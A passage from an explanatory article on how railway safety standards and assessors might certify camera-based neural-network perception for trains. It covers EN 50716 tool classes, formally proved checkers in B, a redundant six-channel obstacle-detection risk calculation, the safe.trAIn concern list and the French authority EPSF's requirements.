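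- Tiny changes to an image can completely change the answer, because the network has learned correlations and not causes.

Traceability is a further obstacle because developers must link each part of the design and code to a requirement, and show that anything they cannot link does not affect safety. Nobody can link millions of trained parameters to individual requirements, so the manufacturer must either show that the network's errors cannot endanger the train or justify a departure from the standard.

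A draft amendment from April 2026, in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, would keep the rating but clarify that it applies to functions that run in the finished system, and not directly to tools that help engineers write code or data. CLEARSY's use of Claude to draft data rules would then be outside the rating's scope. The draft also advises developers to record which model version they used and to consider keeping a local copy, so that they can reproduce the results years later. Developers can't keep a local copy of a model that runs only on its provider's servers. The national committees had until 26 June 2026 to comment, and iTeh Standards gives April 2027 as the publication date.

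### A certificate for ProB is not a certificate for the train

ProB's certificates place it in class T2, for tools that can miss an error but cannot put one into the running software. Under EN 50716, developers who use a T2 tool for SIL 1 to SIL 4 must justify choosing it, work out how its output could be wrong, and use only versions they have justified. These duties concern the tool, not whether the engineers gave it the right formula to check.

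In the shunting yard example, ProB confirmed that the locomotive never gets into danger if every movement follows a completely correct detection. When a real network supplied the detections, at most 82.8% of runs were safe in the settings where the locomotive covered any distance. ProB could have been free of bugs in both cases, because the first result assumed correct detections and the network's detections were not always correct.

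The T2 class would also stop applying if ProB were used in operating the train, because CENELEC treats a tool that contributes to the system's functions in operation as part of the system's software. If ProB ran on the locomotive as a shield, as it did for the motorway agent, its more than 150,000 lines of Prolog would have to meet the shield's integrity level. It would be more practical to prove the shield in B, generate code from it, and use ProB only during development.

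### A skeleton safety case

The table outlines a safety case for a locomotive that reads stop signs (Sh0) and "track free" signs (Sh1) with a camera network and has a checker proved in B. The available evidence comes from the experiments described earlier.

| Claim | Kind of evidence needed | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tolerable rate of passing stop signs is known | Hazard analysis | EU design targets | A figure for human drivers, if the aim is to match them |
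| The steering software never exceeds the latest valid permission | Proof in B | Model checks of reduced yards, assuming perfect detection | The proof, and a rule that makes old permissions expire |
| The checker's code follows its definition of each sign | Proof in B | A definition and a Python prototype | The B version, and proved replacements for the OpenCV functions |
| A sign that the checker accepts is really that sign | Field data | 2 wrong acceptances among 30,619 false detections, on generated images | Independent images from real yards |
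| The locomotive stops if the network misses a stop sign | Proof of the shield, simulation of the whole system | A simple shield, with 82.8% safe runs | A better shield, tested on image sequences from whole journeys |
| The map of the signals is correct | Data validation and a survey of the yard | Certified tools for the validation | The survey |
| The images are current, and the locomotive knows where it is | Hardware tests | Signed and timestamped images in a model car | Both functions for this locomotive |
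| The computer runs the proved program correctly | Redundant hardware and software | CLEARSY's certified platform | A version that can process images |
| The locomotive runs only in conditions covered by the tests | Assumption, supported by monitoring | Operating rules could set the limits | A reliable way to detect unfamiliar conditions |

B can provide strong evidence about the steering software, the shield and the checker's code. It cannot show that an accepted sign is real. That claim needs field data, and it is easy to underestimate how much.

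Suppose the locomotive approaches ten stop signs an hour and may misread and pass one at most once in 10 million hours, or once in 100 million approaches. Splitting this target between the network and the checker seems to make it manageable. If the network misreads a stop sign as "track free" on one approach in 10,000, and the checker accepts one in 10,000 of these misreadings, the two together meet the target.

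By the 3/n rule, testing the network then takes 30,000 approaches without a misreading. Testing the checker takes 30,000 misreadings, all of which it must reject. But a network this good misreads only one sign in 10,000, so collecting that many misreadings takes 300 million approaches, exactly as many as testing the network and checker together would take.

KI-LOK could collect 30,619 false detections quickly because its networks made so many mistakes. Engineers could test a checker on a poor network's mistakes and then use it with a good network. They would have to assume that the good network's rare mistakes are no harder to catch than the poor network's, but those rare mistakes may well occur on the most deceptive images.

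### Taking the network out of the safety argument

CLEARSY's approach relies entirely on the controller proved in B for safety. If the controller rejects every dangerous output, the network's errors only cause unnecessary stops. This fits EN 50716 well, because the network then does not affect safety and nobody needs to trace its parameters to requirements. The controller is ordinary software, which engineers can develop with techniques that are highly recommended in the standard.

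A rejection must always lead to a safe state. CLEARSY's controller reports a free distance of 0 when it rejects a path. In the KI-LOK simulation, by contrast, the steering software kept using an old permission after the checker had rejected a stop sign, so rejections caused accidents.

A more serious objection is that the hardest claim, that the space above the track is free, remains unproved. The controller checks that two rails are visible, but someone can stand beside them without hiding either one. CLEARSY could narrow its claim so that the controller certifies only where the track runs. Another sensor, such as lidar, would then have to show that the space above it is free, and the safety case would need separate evidence for that sensor.

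### Six detectors and one obstacle

Another approach is to keep obstacle detection in the safety argument and calculate how often it fails. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) does this for a driverless freight train that travels at up to 120 km/h. The train has three detection modules, each with two channels that use separate cameras. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. The train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track, so detection fails only if all six channels miss the same obstacle.

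The calculation goes like this:

1. Each channel misses 4% of obstacles. (Published results at the time suggested that neither kind of channel could get below 2%.)
2. Both channels in a module miss an obstacle with probability 0.04² = 0.0016.
3. All three modules miss it with probability 0.0016³, or about 4 in a billion.
4. An obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice a day, or 2/24 times an hour.
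5. The rate of dangerous failures is 2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

Gleirscher and colleagues compare this with a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit for SIL 3, because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. The result is almost 300 times better than required. (Their figure for a single module, 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, doesn't follow from their inputs, which give about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The final result is unaffected.)

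The calculation multiplies probabilities as if the misses were independent. The target of less than 10⁻⁷ per hour allows all six channels together to miss at most 1.2 obstacles in a million, but one module alone misses 1,600. So the design fails its target if more than about one in 1,300 of that module's misses has a cause that also affects the other two modules.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for independence. For each test image, an algorithm marks the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, and a statistical test checks whether the two sets of pixels are connected. If they are, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure. But two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so their sets ought to be connected. Two channels could also use different pixels and still both miss a person in dark clothing. Counting joint misses would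 be more convincing, though it would take very many obstacles to confirm such a low rate.

Bad weather is an obvious shared cause of failure. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect that its images are unusable and stop the train. They also suggest adding radar and lidar, whose independence would need evidence too.

EN 50129 is also a formal obstacle because, according to Gleirscher and colleagues, it accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. A trained network's errors are systematic, since the same image always produces the same mistake. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore use ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products of all kinds, which allows a safety case to include the errors that remain after training. Peleska and colleagues had earlier judged certification under this standard feasible for driverless metro and freight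 trains.

UL 4600 doesn't set numerical targets for integrity levels, so the limit of 10⁻⁷ has to come from elsewhere. It also isn't a European railway standard, and a European authority may not accept it as an established rule. A manufacturer could still use it to organise an explicit risk estimate under EU law. This would make the argument admissible, but the manufacturer would still have to show that the six channels fail independently.

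### Twenty-two concerns

The German project safe.trAIn worked on obstacle detection for a driverless regional train. It started from a list of things that can go wrong with machine learning and looked for evidence against each. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes this method, which the project used to structure an example safety case.

The list has 22 concerns, such as inaccurate labels, biased data and lack of robustness. Engineers break each one down into concrete goals for their system. For a regional train, robustness includes coping with fog and heavy rain, which would hardly matter for a vehicle inside a factory. They then set verifiable requirements, with numerical thresholds where possible, and decide at which stage of development to collect the evidence. Much of this can run automatically whenever the network is retrained.

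Zeller and Schnitzer identify suitable methods for 17 of the concerns. They dismiss one, a change in what counts as an obstacle, because people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. The project could not show that it had dealt with the other four:

| Concern | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Differences between synthetic and real images | A demonstration that the differences do not matter |
| Unreliability in rare situations | Ways to find such situations in advance and recognise unfamiliar ones in service |
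| Uncertainty in the network's answers | The project did not address this |
| Changes in the data after the train enters service | Methods exist, but the project had not applied them |

These gaps concern the rare and unfamiliar situations on which a claim of one failure in millions of hours depends. Zeller and Schnitzer also accept that such lists may be incomplete, and that experts often have to set the thresholds by judgement because the effect on the whole train is unclear. A network could meet every threshold without anyone knowing its failure rate per hour.

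In return, the method shows assessors what is missing, whereas a single calculated failure rate can hide a weak assumption. The method can also use evidence from the other approaches. For example, a controller proved in B would reduce the number of network errors that matter for safety, and the thresholds could then apply mainly to the rest.

### What the French authority wants to see

EPSF describes its paper as initial thoughts and says that it has no expertise in machine learning. It sets four requirements for a system with a learned component:

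- **Accuracy.** The applicant must demonstrate how accurate each output is under stated conditions of use.
- **Monitoring.** Someone must check that this accuracy lasts. A new windscreen tint or a new type of signal gantry could reduce it.
- **Reproducibility.** After an incident, investigators must be able to replay what the component did. For now, EPSF takes this to mean that learning stops before the train enters service and that the train records the component's inputs.
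- **Critical review.** The people who use or investigate the component must have the skills and tools to question its answers.

EPSF uses an example to show why accuracy matters separately for each output. A camera system reports a person, an animal, a tree, a rock, smoke or no obstacle. The train brakes for the first four, so mistaking a person for a rock is harmless. But it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed when it detects smoke, to avoid stopping beside a fire. Mistaking a person for smoke could therefore be fatal, even if it hardly changes the system's average accuracy.

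In the conference paper *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at EPSF write that formally demonstrating such accuracy seems difficult to envisage. They therefore expect part of the safety case to be statistical, but leave open how many tests would be enough. A certificate checker would not settle that question, but if the train stored each certificate, investigators could see which contours the checker had found and why it had accepted them.

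The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, affects trains mainly through future railway rules. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under certain EU laws, including the directive on rail interoperability. Most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to products under that directive, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements, for example on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, into account when it writes new railway rules. The original text applies the high-risk classification from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The date of the new railway rules matters more to a train manufacturer than either of these dates.

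No project described here has led to the approval of a learned perception function for a vital railway task. KI-LOK and safe.trAIn were research projects, CLEARSY's controller is a prototype, and Gleirscher and colleagues assessed a design on paper. In 2023, CENELEC wrote that products with built-in machine learning were limited to industries without requirements for rigorous software verification. Until an authority approves such a function and it has a good service record, later applicants cannot justify theirs by comparison with an existing one.
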